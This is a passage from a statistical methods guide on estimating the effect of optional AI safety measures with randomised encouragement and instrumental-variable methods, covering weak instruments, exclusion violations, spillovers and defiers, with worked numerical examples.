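With incident rates of 10.4% and 11.6% and 50,000 deployments in each half, the standard error of the difference is 0.198 percentage points. The Wald ratio divides that difference by 0.30, the difference in uptake, which gives an estimated fall of 4.0 points. The standard error is also divided by 0.30 and becomes 0.66 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from a 5.3-point fall to a 2.7-point fall.

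This shortcut ignores the error in the first-stage estimate. With so many deployments, that estimate is typically off by only a quarter of a point out of 30. The fuller formula in Angrist and Kolesár (2021), *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, allows for this error and gives 0.655 points instead of 0.660.

If the halves are equal, N is the total number of deployments, p is the average incident rate and c is the share of compliers, the standard error is roughly (2/c) × √(p(1 − p)/N). Solving for N gives the sample a developer needs to reach a chosen standard error:

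N ≈ 4p(1 − p) / (c² × SE²).

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the complier share. Halving the share of compliers halves the difference between the two groups' incident rates, but chance variation stays about the same because it comes from incidents in all deployments. In the example, never-takers account for more than three-quarters of the incidents in each half, which the message does not affect. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many deployments. A study with 30% compliers needs about 11 times the sample of one that could force the measure on a random half.

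With 10,000 deployments instead of 100,000, the interval runs from an 8.1-point fall to a 0.1-point rise. The measure halves the compliers' risk, but a study of this size would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting that reduction.

### Fewer compliers, rarer incidents

The table below varies the invented example in two ways. In the rows with a 5% first stage, a weaker message raises uptake from 10% to 15%, and the measure still lowers the compliers' incident rate by 4 points. In the rows with rare incidents, every incident rate is smaller by the same factor, so 1 in 1,000 unencouraged deployments has an incident and the measure still halves the compliers' risk. The last column gives the number of deployments needed for an 80% chance that the interval excludes zero.

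| First stage | Incident rate without the message | Complier effect, in points | 95% interval with 100,000 deployments | Deployments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11.6% | −4.0 | −5.3 to −2.7 | 21,000 |
| 5% | 11.6% | −4.0 | −11.9 to +3.9 | 800,000 |
| 30% | 0.1% | −0.034 | −0.16 to +0.09 | 2.8 million |
| 5% | 0.1% | −0.034 | −0.81 to +0.75 | 105 million |

In the third row, the developer would compare about 45 deployments that had an incident in the encouraged half with 50 in the other, a difference too small to support any conclusion. For a given proportional reduction in risk, the sample needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the incident rate, so rare incidents make the problem of having few compliers much worse.

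Some of the harms that developers worry about most are at least this rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. That figure counts users who may be in danger, and the share whom a chatbot harms is presumably much lower. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so OpenAI could in principle run even the study in the last row, but a company with 100,000 business customers could not.

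A developer with too few deployments can lengthen the study, which gives more of them time to have an incident. But customers change their settings over time, and unencouraged ones may adopt the measure on their own, which shrinks the first stage.

### How many people turn on optional protections

The best public counts of uptake come from parental controls on social media, not from AI products. The Washington Post, as quoted by Social Media Today, reported that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on by the end of 2022, and that only a single-digit percentage of the parents involved had changed any of their children's settings. The Hill reported that fewer than 1% of minors on Snapchat and on Discord had parents who used the monitoring tools, based on figures the platforms released after a US Senate hearing in January 2024.

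Surveys give much higher numbers. *Parents Are Underestimating Their Kids' Digital Lives* (2026), a Family Online Safety Institute survey of American and Australian families, found that 49% of those with smartphone access had parental controls on the device. Greenfield's *Parents are worried about their kids' smartphone use* (2025) reports that the institute's 2025 survey found 47% for smartphones and 35% for game consoles. These figures are not strictly comparable with ours, because controls built into a phone differ from supervision inside one app. Parents may also report controls that they set up once and no longer use, so a developer should plan its study around logs rather than survey answers.

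AI companies have published less. Firstpost's *ChatGPT rolls out parental controls* (2025) explains that when OpenAI introduced the controls in September 2025, a parent and a teenager each needed an account and had to link them. Linking is still optional, and there seems to be no public count of linked families. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). This figure is not a first stage, because many of those conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway. Withholding reminders from a random group of teenagers would show how many.

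Low uptake leaves room for a large first stage, because there are few always-takers and a strong enough push could move almost everyone else. But if 99% of families ignore a tool that the platform already advertises, one more message is unlikely to persuade 30% of them to use it. In the invented example, suppose the message doubled uptake from 0.5% to 1%. With 100,000 deployments, the standard error of the complier effect would be about 40 percentage points, so the interval would extend nearly 80 points either side of the estimate.

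### Weak instruments

Researchers usually judge an instrument by its first-stage F-statistic, which is the square of the ratio of the first stage to its standard error. F is about 13,600 in the original example, about 575 for the message that raises uptake from 10% to 15%, and 84 for the one that doubles uptake from 0.5%. A common rule of thumb is that F should be at least 10, and all three are well above that. But F does not depend on incidents, so it cannot show whether a study will provide any information about them.

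F is meant to detect a different problem, called weak-instrument bias. Suppose the message didn't change uptake at all. The two halves would still differ slightly in uptake, because chance would put a few more always-takers in one of them. In the example, always-takers have an incident rate of 2%, and unencouraged deployments with the measure off have a rate of 12.7%. The half with more always-takers would tend to have fewer incidents, and this difference would appear in the ratio as an effect of the measure. The estimates would vary widely, but their median would be −10.7 points, the same misleading gap between users and non-users that randomising the message was supposed to avoid. An encouragement that changes uptake in a few deployments produces a milder version of this error, which here would make the measure look more protective than it is.

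The bias is worst when an analyst combines many weak instruments. Angrist and Kolesár describe a 1995 reanalysis of a study of schooling and earnings that had used 180 instruments built from people's quarter of birth. Replacing the real quarters of birth with random ones hardly changed the estimates or standard errors. A developer could introduce the same bias by splitting its customers into 180 segments and treating the message to each segment as a separate instrument.

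Econometricians disagree about how much to worry about a weak instrument when there is only one. Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2022), in *Valid t-Ratio Inference for IV*, showed that an F above 10 does not guarantee that a nominal 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time. For that guarantee to hold in every possible case, F must exceed 104.7. Below that, they multiply the standard error by a factor that depends on F and is about 1.75 when F is 10. When they applied this correction to papers published in the *American Economic Review* between 2013 and 2019, about a quarter of the statistically significant results with an F above 10 lost significance.

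Angrist and Kolesár reply that the guarantee covers cases that rarely arise. The usual interval fails badly only if the instrument is weak and the choice to take the treatment is very strongly related to the outcome. They measure the strength of that relationship by the correlation between the chance error in the first stage and the chance error in the outcome comparison, after removing the treatment's effect. If that correlation is below 0.565 in absolute value, the interval is reliable however weak the instrument is. In three well-known studies they re-examined, the correlation never exceeded 0.47.

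In the invented example the correlation is about 0.1, and with incidents at 1 in 1,000 it is below 0.01. Whether a deployment has the measure on does little to predict whether it will have an incident. So for most safety measures with rare incidents, the usual confidence interval probably contains the true effect about as often as it should, but it is too wide. An exception would be a measure that many customers switch on because they have just had an incident.

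Angrist and Kolesár attribute a further objection to Keane and Neal (2022). Even if the usual interval misses the true value only 5% of the time, most of the misses may be on one side. They tend to occur when chance has pulled the estimate towards the naive comparison, because the computed standard error then tends to be too small. Angrist and Kolesár accept this pattern but do not think it makes the interval unreliable, since it still contains the true value as often as it should. For a safety measure like the invented one, though, the misses would tend to overstate protection, which a developer has reason to care about.

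### Anderson–Rubin intervals

Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin published a method in 1949 that avoids dividing by the first stage. The analyst picks a candidate value b for the complier effect and calculates Y − b × D for every deployment. If b is right, the subtraction removes the measure's effect, and the encouraged and unencouraged halves should have the same average apart from chance. For a candidate of −4 points, the encouraged half averages 10.4 + 4 × 0.40 = 12.0 and the unencouraged half 11.6 + 4 × 0.10 = 12.0, so the test does not reject this candidate. The 95% interval consists of every candidate that the test does not reject at the 5% level.

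The Anderson–Rubin interval has the right coverage whether the instrument is strong or weak. With 10,000 deployments in the original example, it runs from an 8.0-point fall to a 0.1-point rise, almost the same as the usual interval. If the message raised uptake only from 10% to 11% in that sample, F would be about 2.7 and the Anderson–Rubin interval would include every possible effect. The interval extends without limit whenever F is below 3.84, which means the first stage is too small to distinguish from zero. It can still exclude a range of effects in the middle, including zero if the two halves' incident rates differ significantly.

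Testing a candidate effect of zero amounts to testing whether the encouragement changed the incident rate. If the incident rates in the two halves are statistically indistinguishable, dividing their difference by the first stage cannot produce evidence that the measure works. The method is less attractive with many instruments because each extra one can widen the interval, according to *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (2025). With one randomised message and a strong first stage, it has almost no drawback, so a developer may as well report it. Yet Lee and colleagues found it in fewer than 3% of the analyses in their sample.

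Discarding studies with a low F is a poor substitute. When a weak message passes the cutoff, it is often because chance put more willing adopters in the encouraged half, and selection distorts the estimate most in those samples. Angrist and Kolesár show that discarding a study only if the estimated first stage has the wrong sign works better, for example if uptake was lower among deployments that got the message. This rule roughly halves the median bias without making the intervals less reliable.

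### The price of a stronger push

The obvious way to get more compliers is to strengthen the encouragement. Zvika Krieger, a former director of Meta's responsible innovation team, told the Washington Post that parental controls do little unless the default settings are restrictive, as Firstpost reports. OpenAI has since moved towards restrictive defaults. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it automatically gives the protected version to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. A developer that randomised a default like this could expect a far larger first stage than with a message.

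But a stronger encouragement would measure the effect on a different group of customers. Suppose the invented developer turns the measure on by default for a random half of its deployments, and half of the former never-takers leave it on. The first stage doubles to 60%. Suppose also, for illustration, that the measure does nothing for these new compliers because it doesn't cover the risky things they do. The effect of the encouragement is still −1.2 points, so the ratio is −2, with an interval from −2.6 to −1.4. The message gave −4, with an interval from −5.3 to −2.7. The intervals don't overlap, although both studies are sound and test the same measure. If the measure had worked especially well for the new compliers, the estimated effect would have been larger instead.

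Stronger encouragement may also affect incidents directly, for instance by making customers more careful, which is why Spotify warns of a tension between relevance and exclusion. Weak encouragement is also risky because, as *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (2023) points out, the ratio divides any direct effect by the first stage. With a first stage of 5%, a message that lowered the incident rate by 0.1 points other than through uptake of the measure would add 2 points to the measure's apparent protection.

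## Exclusion: when the encouragement changes harm by another route

Exclusion means that the encouragement affects incidents only through uptake. If Y(z, d) is a deployment's outcome with encouragement z and setting d, exclusion requires Y(1, d) = Y(0, d) for both settings, so a message that doesn't change the setting can't change the outcome. Randomising the message does not guarantee this, because customers still choose what to do after reading it.

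In the proof, the always-takers and never-takers dropped out of the comparison only because of exclusion. If the message changes the incident rate of either group, that change stays in the numerator, and the Wald ratio includes it in the estimated effect on compliers. Spotify considers exclusion often the hardest assumption to defend in product experiments of this kind.

### How exclusion fails for AI deployments

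A message recommending a safety measure usually explains why to use it. The market-research company that needs live browsing will leave Lockdown Mode off, but its staff may learn from the message what prompt injection is and stop connecting ChatGPT to client files. The company would then still be a never-taker, but at lower risk than before. Spotify expects intrusive prompts to cause the most trouble among people who never wanted the feature. Always-takers could instead read the message as confirmation that they are safe and take more risks.

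The encouragement may also arrive at the same time as other changes. On the day OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, it also introduced standard "Elevated Risk" labels for certain features that connect its products to the web. An analyst who compared incidents before and after that date would attribute any effect of the labels to the mode.

Less obviously, a discount can change outcomes even for people whose choice it doesn't affect. *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models* (Jones, 2015) gives the example of a randomly assigned university tuition subsidy. The subsidy persuades some students to enrol, but students who would have enrolled anyway also get the money and may work less after graduating. Their lower earnings would then distort the estimated return to a degree. Similarly, if an AI developer offers a discount for turning on a safety measure, the always-takers also get it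 and may spend the savings on using the system more, causing more incidents. A surcharge for leaving the measure off would fall on the never-takers instead.

A message can change which incidents the developer hears about. The invented example assumed that the developer learns of every serious incident. Suppose instead that it relies on operators' reports, and that operators without the message report 80% of their incidents, while those who got it recognise more of them and report 90%. The recorded incident rates are then 9.28% without the message and 9.36% with it, and the ratio is +0.3 points. A measure that halves the compliers' risk now looks slightly harmful. Underreporting biases the estimate less when it is equal in both halves. If both halves reported 80%, the ratio would be −3.2 points, and the compliers' recorded risk would still fall by half.

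Finally, a customer may adopt part of the measure while the log shows it as off. An administrator might read about Lockdown Mode, decide that it is too strict, and tighten the workspace's ordinary settings instead, for example by removing apps that have access to sensitive data. These changes protect a deployment that the analysis counts as unprotected. A developer that logs those settings can include them in its definition of uptake. It is harder to account for customers who become more careful in ways that are not logged.

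### The size of the bias

Suppose a quarter of the never-takers in the invented example respond to the message by tightening their settings by hand, and this lowers their incident rate by 4 points. The incident rate across all never-takers then falls by 1 point, from 15% to 14%. The encouraged half's incident rate is 9.8% instead of 10.4%, so the effect of the encouragement is −1.8 points. Recorded uptake has not changed, so the ratio is −1.8 / 0.30 = −6 points, while the true complier effect is −4 points.

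With 100,000 deployments, the 95% interval runs from −7.3 to −4.7 and excludes the true effect. A larger study would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

For the general formula, let u, v and w be the direct effects of the message on always-takers, compliers and never-takers. A direct effect is the change in a group's incident rate with its setting held fixed, which for compliers means with the measure on. The same subtraction as in the proof now gives

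E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = c·(C₁ − C₀) + a·u + c·v + n·w,

where C₁ is the compliers' rate with the measure on but no message. Dividing by c, the first stage, gives

Wald ratio = (C₁ − C₀) + (a·u + c·v + n·w) / c.

So the bias is the direct effect times the share of deployments it touches, divided by the complier share. In the invented example, a direct effect of −1 point has these consequences:

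| Deployments the message affects directly | Share | Bias, in points | Wald ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 10% | −0.3 | −4.3 |
| Compliers | 30% | −1.0 | −5.0 |
| Never-takers | 60% | −2.0 | −6.0 |
| All | 100% | −3.3 | −7.3 |

Jones derives the always-taker term and uses it, with figures from other studies, to correct an instrumental-variable estimate of 22% for the return to college. If there are two always-takers for every complier, and the subsidy lowers the always-takers' later earnings by 5%, the bias is −10 points and the corrected return is 32%. Jones also points out that a more generous subsidy reduces the bias by creating more compliers, but increases it by giving the always-takers more money to react to.

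The developer's logs may contain no trace of the problem. In the original logs, where the ratio is −4, the never-takers' incident rate might have been 17% without the message, which brought it down to 15%. In the unencouraged half, 5,700 of the deployments with the measure off had an incident. The 30,000 never-takers would account for 5,100 of these, leaving 600 among the 15,000 compliers, or 4%. That is also the compliers' rate with the measure on, so the measure would do nothing. The same logs fit a useless measure with an instructive message just as well as a measure that halves the compliers' risk. No statistical test could tell these two cases apart, though such tests can catch some violations of the assumptions. Słoczyński and colleagues note that these tests have had little influence on applied work.

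The developer can calculate how large a direct effect would overturn the result. Spotify suggests assuming a small effect on never-takers, perhaps taken from a related experiment, and recalculating. Here each point of direct effect on never-takers moves the ratio by 2 points, so an effect of 2 points would explain the whole result. A developer could be fairly comfortable with that margin if its earlier warnings had never changed incident rates by more than a tenth of a point, but not if it had never measured the effect of a warning.

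### The influenza reminders

The influenza experiment shows how exclusion can fail in practice. McDonald, Hiu and Tierney ran it from 1978 to 1980 in a primary-care practice attached to a large public teaching hospital. The physicians' letters were computer-generated reminders about patients with an appointment who were eligible for the vaccine. Hirano, Imbens and colleagues (2000), in *Assessing the effect of an influenza vaccine in an encouragement design*, reanalysed the data on 2,893 patients from 1980, when the epidemic was particularly severe:

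| | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Patients vaccinated | 19.0% | 30.7% |
| Patients later hospitalised with respiratory problems | 9.2% | 7.8% |

The hospitalisation rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with the reminder, a reduction of about 15%, but the difference was not statistically significant. McDonald and colleagues found a larger, significant reduction over all three years and thought the extra vaccinations most likely explained it.

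If they were right, the Wald ratio estimates the vaccine's effect on compliers. The raw figures give about −12 percentage points. Hirano and colleagues used a Bayesian model that accounts for age and chronic lung disease and keeps each group's hospitalisation rate between 0 and 100%. With exclusion imposed on everyone, the model estimates that vaccination cut the compliers' rate from 12.1% to 3.9%, a fall of 8.2 points.

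They then asked which patients exclusion was plausible for. Never-takers went unvaccinated even when their physician got a reminder, presumably because neither doctor nor patient saw much danger, so the physician probably did nothing else for them either. Always-takers tended to be older and more likely to have lung disease. A physician reminded about flu might have vaccinated them earlier in the season, advised them on avoiding infection or given them other treatment. Hirano and colleagues therefore dropped the assumption for always-takers and kept it for never-takers. The estimates below are in percentage points, with their standard deviations in brackets:

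| Effect of the reminder on | Exclusion for both groups | Exclusion for never-takers only |
|---|---|---|
| Compliers | −8.2 (6.8) | −3.7 (7.8) |
| Always-takers | 0, by assumption | −5.3 (3.2) |
| Never-takers | 0, by assumption | 0, by assumption |

The reminder seems to have helped patients who would have been vaccinated anyway at least as much as those it caused to be vaccinated. In the bias formula, a direct effect of −5.3 points on always-takers adds about −8.6 points to the ratio, because there are 19.0 always-takers for every 11.7 compliers. Adding the compliers' −3.7 points gives the −12 in the raw data. On these estimates, roughly 70% of the fall in hospitalisations came from patients whose vaccination status the reminder did not change.

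These estimates are very uncertain. The estimate of −5.3 for always-takers is only about 1.7 standard deviations from zero. The data contain a single hospitalisation rate for vaccinated patients whose physicians got reminders, and how the model divides it between always-takers and compliers depends partly on the model's form and prior assumptions. Hirano and colleagues also lacked records of which patients shared a doctor, so they may have understated the uncertainty. The experiment offers little evidence either way on whether flu vaccines work, because it cannot separate the vaccine's effect from the effects of whatever else the reminded physicians did.

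Exclusion can fail among compliers even if it holds perfectly for always-takers and never-takers. A physician who vaccinates a patient because of the reminder may also give that patient advice, and the estimate for compliers then combines the effects of the shot and the advice. Hirano and colleagues note that drug trials guard against this by blinding, so that patients and doctors don't know who got the real drug. Encouragement designs can rarely use blinding, because people have to notice an encouragement for it to work.

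### Displaced incidents

The theorem rules out interference, where one deployment's uptake affects another's incidents. Hirano and colleagues also assumed no interference, but admitted that this assumption was undesirably strong for an infectious disease. They thought it would be more plausible if the units were families instead of individuals.

For an AI safety measure, the obvious worry is displacement by attackers. Suppose half of the 600 incidents that the message averts in the invented example move to deployments without the measure, spread evenly, and always hit one that would otherwise have had no incident. The unencouraged half has more unprotected deployments, so it takes more of the displaced incidents:

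| | Encouraged half | Unencouraged half |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments with the measure off | 30,000 | 45,000 |
| Deployments with an incident, before displacement | 5,200 | 5,800 |
| Displaced incidents | 120 | 180 |
| Deployments with an incident, after displacement | 5,320 | 5,980 |

The difference between the halves grows from 600 to 660 and the ratio from −4 to −4.4 points, while the net number of incidents averted falls from 600 to 300. The measure looks better than before, although it averts half as many incidents. A developer that took the difference between the halves as the number averted would report more than double the true figure.

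Displacement is more likely with some attacks than others. An instruction planted on a public web page affects any unprotected agent that reads it, and protecting one customer does not make another more likely to read it. An attacker who chooses targets one at a time, however, can move on to an unprotected customer. Customers can displace incidents too. If employees find the measure inconvenient and take their riskiest work to another company's AI, half of the apparently averted incidents might happen there, outside the developer's logs, and the ratio would still be −4.

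The measure can also protect deployments that don't use it. Suppose that compromised accounts attack others, so for every two incidents the measure averts directly, it also prevents a third at an unprotected deployment. By the same arithmetic, the ratio shrinks to −3.6 points, while the number of incidents averted rises to 900.

*Causal Spillover Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (2020) shows that, with spillovers, the ratio is usually a weighted combination of direct and spillover effects whose weights add up to more than one. Unlike an ordinary average, the ratio can therefore fall outside the range of the effects it combines.

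Interference can start even earlier, with uptake. *Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Network Interference and Noncompliance* (2020) models people who choose a treatment partly based on what they expect their neighbours to choose, so encouraging one person changes others' decisions. A consultant who manages AI systems for ten firms might get the message for one of them and turn the measure on for all ten. Some unencouraged deployments then have the measure on because of the message, so comparing the halves understates the message's effect on uptake.

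### Randomising clusters

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists interference among the problems that existing reporting standards neglect, and advises researchers to choose the unit of randomisation based on how units affect one another. If attackers mostly move between companies in the same industry, the developer can send the message to every deployment in some industries and to none in others.

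All 300 displaced incidents would then stay in the encouraged industries. The incident rate there would be 11.0%, against 11.6% elsewhere, and the difference would correctly reflect the 300 incidents averted. Dividing that difference by 0.30 gives −2 points, while the complier effect is still −4 points, because half of the incidents that compliers avoid move to their unprotected neighbours. The −2 is the net effect of each additional protected deployment, which is often more useful to a developer, provided that the report labels it correctly. *Spillover Effects in Cluster Randomized Trials with Noncompliance* (2018) addresses this combination of spillover and noncompliance.

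Cluster randomisation makes the estimate less precise, because deployments in the same industry tend to have incidents at the same time. 100,000 deployments in 40 industries therefore provide much less information than 100,000 independent ones. Cluster randomisation also fails if attackers cross the boundaries between clusters.

A two-stage design can measure the displacement. The developer first picks industries at random, then encourages a random half of the deployments within them and leaves the other industries alone. Unencouraged deployments in the chosen industries would have an incident rate of 11.96%, compared with 11.6% in the untouched industries. The difference of 0.36 percentage points is the harm displaced onto them. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) used data from such a design to show that a large programme to improve attendance had spillover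 effects. It also cites work by Kang and Imbens that extends the design to treatments people can decline, under the name "peer encouragement".

*Causal Spillover Effects Using Instrumental Variables* shows that two-stage least squares can estimate direct and spillover effects together. In the simplest case, where deployments are in pairs, the regression includes a deployment's own uptake and its partner's as treatments, and uses the two deployments' encouragements as instruments. If unencouraged deployments can also get the measure, the method requires a further assumption that limits how much outcomes vary between kinds of deployment. The analyst must also know which deployments can affect each other, which is harder to establish for attackers' targets than for members of a household.

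### Placebo messages and other defences

A developer that worries about what customers learn from the message can randomise a third group to a placebo message, with the same explanation of the risk but no switch and no mention of the measure. Suppose again that the explanation lowers the never-takers' incident rate by 1 point and affects nobody else:

| | Uptake | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 10% | 11.6% |
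| Placebo message | 10% | 11.0% |
| Full message | 40% | 9.8% |

Comparing the full message with the placebo gives −1.2 / 0.30 = −4 points, the correct answer. Comparing the placebo with no message shows that the explanation alone lowered the overall incident rate by 0.6 points, which is useful because explanations are easy to provide. If compliers also learn from the explanation, the first comparison gives the effect of the measure on compliers who already understand the risk.

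This works only if people in both groups react to the explanation in the same way. Customers who have just declined a switch may feel they have dealt with the matter, while customers who see only a warning may look for something to do about it. The placebo would then lower never-takers' risk by more than the full message does, and the comparison would understate the measure's effect.

Jones proposes the equivalent for subsidies, which is to give a separate random group an unconditional payment of the same size. Comparing people who got the payment with people who didn't, among those who take the treatment without a subsidy, gives the direct effect of the money on always-takers. An AI developer could do this with account credits. The payment must not change uptake, and the developer can check whether it does.

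To guard against changes in reporting, the developer can search all deployments' logs for incidents in the same way, instead of waiting for operators to report them, and have people grade the results without knowing who got the message. Blind grading alone is not enough, because graders can't grade an incident that nobody reported. It also isn't always fully blind. For example, a grader who reads a transcript in which ChatGPT fails to open a live page has a good idea of whether Lockdown Mode was on.

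The developer can also look for an effect of the message where uptake is impossible. If some deployments run an older version of the product without the switch, the developer can send the message to a random half of them, and any effect on their incidents must come by another route. *Testing the LATE Consequence that Only Compliers Move* (Sood, 2025) proposes a version of this test for cases without such a group. The analyst uses customers' characteristics to predict how much the encouragement changes their uptake, then compares the outcomes of encouraged and unencouraged customers whose predicted change is close to zero.

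A null result from a small group is weak reassurance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a direct effect that lowers the incident rate from 15% to 14%, the developer would need about 39,000 deployments without the switch. Customers without the switch may also react differently from the rest, since a company still running an old version of the product may not read its messages.

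## Monotonicity: when a push turns some deployments away

Monotonicity requires D(1) ≥ D(0) for every deployment, so no deployment can have the measure off because of the encouragement. A rise in average uptake does not establish this. In the invented example, the message raises uptake from 10% to 40%. The same 30-point rise would occur if the message led 35% of deployments to turn the measure on and another 5% to turn it off, because the first stage is only the difference between those two shares.

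The logs do limit how many defiers there can be. Defiers have the measure on when unencouraged and off when encouraged, so their share can't exceed either uptake in the unencouraged half or non-uptake in the encouraged half (de Chaisemartin, 2017, *Tolerating defiance?*). In the example these are 10% and 60%, so at most 10% of deployments are defiers. When hardly anyone uses a measure unprompted, defiers must be rare, though they can still matter if compliers are rare too.

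### How a push can backfire

Suppose an operator turned the measure on months ago and forgot about it, and the product has seemed slow ever since. A message recommending the measure then explains what it restricts. The operator realises that the measure has been slowing the product down and switches it off. Without the message, the operator would have left the measure on, so this deployment is a defier.

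A forced default can have the same result. An administrator plans to turn the measure on next month, but the developer turns it on first without asking. The administrator is annoyed, pins the old setting and drops the plan. An administrator who pins the old setting but would never have used the measure is a never-taker.

Psychologists call this kind of resistance to pressure reactance, and *Toggling the Defiers to Relax Monotonicity* (2026) notes that the usual monotonicity assumption rules it out. Financial incentives can also have the opposite of their intended effect. De Chaisemartin cites evidence that payments sometimes weaken people's own motivation, and a study in which fining parents for collecting their children late from daycare made more of them late. A discount for turning on a safety measure could similarly lead customers to think the measure is a nuisance.

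### The ratio with defiers

Without monotonicity, the defiers' terms in the proof of the theorem do not drop out. If c and f are the shares of compliers and defiers, and τ_c and τ_f are the average effects of the measure on them, then

Wald ratio = (c·τ_c − f·τ_f) / (c − f).

The defiers' term has a minus sign because the message leads them to drop the measure. If the measure was protecting them, they have more incidents after the message, and the ratio counts the extra incidents against the measure.

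This can reverse the sign of the estimate. The following variant of the invented example keeps uptake at 40% and 10%:

| Kind | Share of deployments | Effect of the measure, in points | Change in incidents due to the message, per 50,000 deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 5% | any | 0 |
| Compliers | 35% | −2 | −350 |
| Defiers | 5% | −16 | +400 |
| Never-takers | 55% | any | 0 |

The encouraged half has 50 more deployments with an incident and 15,000 more with the measure on, so the ratio is +0.33 percentage points. The measure appears slightly harmful, although it lowers the incident rate in both groups that respond to the message, by an average of 3.75 points. The sign flips because the measure lowers the incident rate eight times as much for defiers as for compliers, and there are only seven compliers per defier.

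The estimated effect of the encouragement is still correct, because the message did cause 50 extra incidents. The developer should stop sending that message but should not abandon the measure.

Rearranging the formula shows when defiers matter:

Wald ratio = τ_c + (f / (c − f)) × (τ_c − τ_f).

If the measure has the same average effect on compliers and defiers, the bias is zero. In the example, f / (c − f) is one-sixth, so the bias is one-sixth of the 14-point gap between the two effects. Defiers can also make a measure look better than it is. If the measure lowered the compliers' rate by 4 points and had no effect on the defiers, the ratio would be −4.7 instead of −4.

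### When some compliers offset the defiers

De Chaisemartin showed that the ratio can still be the average effect on a real group of compliers. Suppose a subgroup of the compliers is the same size as the defiers and has the same average effect. The two groups then cancel out in both the numerator and the denominator, and the ratio is the average effect on the remaining compliers, which de Chaisemartin calls surviving compliers. Their share of deployments equals the first stage.

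Whether such a group exists is hard to judge directly. For a yes-or-no outcome like an incident, it is enough that the effect on defiers is zero or has the same sign as the ratio. So a developer whose ratio is clearly negative needs to argue only that the measure does not, on average, raise the defiers' incident rate, which is easy to believe for many safety measures.

The logs in the original example, where the ratio is −4, could also have come from a population with 5% defiers and 35% compliers. If the measure lowered the defiers' rate by 16 points and the compliers' by 5.7, the −4 would be the effect on the surviving compliers and would understate the effect on all compliers.

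This argument does not help when the sign is reversed, with a positive ratio and a negative effect on defiers. If the measure never causes an incident, the compliers it protects make up 0.7% of all deployments and the defiers it protects make up 0.8%, so there are too few protected compliers to offset the protected defiers. A developer can therefore more easily defend a finding that a measure protects than a finding that it doesn't.

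De Chaisemartin also simulated 4,000 populations in which the encouragement raised uptake from 10% to 40%, as in the invented example, but with a continuous outcome. The condition held in 67% of them. When the encouragement raised uptake only from 10% to 20%, it held in 43%. These percentages depend on how the simulation drew its populations, so they are not the chance that the condition holds in a real study, but they suggest that a larger first stage makes the condition more likely to hold.

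Nobody could list the surviving compliers, even knowing every deployment's kind and effect, because swapping a surviving complier for an offsetting one with the same effect leaves each group's size and average effect unchanged. The complier profile described earlier, including the share using live browsing, applies to the surviving compliers only if the offsetting compliers also match the defiers on those characteristics.

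*Instrumental Variable Estimation When Compliance is not Deterministic* (2014) uses stochastic monotonicity, a related condition that requires compliers to outnumber defiers within every type of subject.

### When compliers and defiers look different

Słoczyński (2020), in *When Should We (Not) Interpret Linear IV Estimands as LATE?*, studies another condition, weak monotonicity, which allows both compliers and defiers, but never among units with the same observed characteristics. His example is a study of air pollution that used wind direction as the instrument. Wind from the southeast brings pollution to San Francisco, while in Boston the polluting wind comes from the southwest. The same wind can raise pollution in one city and lower it in another, but the condition can still hold because the researcher observes the city.

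For a message about a safety measure, a useful characteristic is whether the measure was on just before the message went out. Suppose that in the sign-reversal example no deployment changes its setting without the message. Then all the defiers had the measure on beforehand and all the compliers had it off:

| Setting before the message | Share of deployments | Uptake if encouraged | Uptake if not | Effect of the message on incidents, in points | Ratio |
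|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 10% | 50% | 100% | +8.0 | −16 |
| Off | 90% | 39% | 0% | −0.8 | −2 |

The developer recovers both effects exactly and can easily see the drop in uptake from 100% to 50%. But adding the previous setting to the standard regression as a control would still give +0.33, because that regression weights each group by its first stage, which is negative for the group that had the measure on. Słoczyński and colleagues give an example where the treatment raises the outcome by 1 in one group and by 4 in another, yet the standard regression estimates an effect of −2.

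A two-stage least squares regression with a separate first stage for each group weights each group's effect by the square of its first stage, which is never negative. Here it gives −4.2, close to the true average of −3.75 across all the deployments that respond. With only two groups, the developer can report both effects. It could also avoid these defiers by sending the message only to deployments that have the measure off.

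Neither approach would work for the administrator who resents a forced default. That deployment had the measure off beforehand, like the compliers, so its earlier setting doesn't distinguish it from them.

*Toggling the Defiers to Relax Monotonicity* proposes a design for such cases, with two encouragements in parallel experiments. One must produce more compliers and fewer defiers than the other. In the simplest case, the effects on compliers and defiers are the same under both encouragements. Subtracting one encouragement's effect on incidents from the other's gives

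(c₁ − c₂)·τ_c + (f₂ − f₁)·τ_f,

where both weights are positive. Dividing by the difference between the two first stages gives an ordinary average of the two effects, which can't have the wrong sign if the measure helps both groups. The developer would have to find two messages that differ in this way, and could not confirm from uptake alone that they do.

Instruments often seem to affect groups differently. Słoczyński replicated 988 regressions from 25 papers published in American Economic Association journals. In the average paper, more than 70% of specifications failed a test of whether the instrument shifted uptake equally in every group. Unequal shifts do not prove that there are defiers, but Słoczyński also found suggestive evidence that some shifts were negative.

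*It's never too LATE* (Dahl, Huber and Mellace, 2017) separates compliers from defiers by their outcomes instead of their characteristics. It applies this method to education, with quarter of birth as the instrument. Laws on the school-leaving age keep children born later in the year in school longer, but some parents delay their children's entry, which can reverse the relationship. The paper finds statistically significant shares of both compliers and defiers, with similar returns to education. The method is less suitable when the outcome is whether an incident occurred, because an outcome with only two values leaves little to separate the groups by.

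### What the logs can rule out

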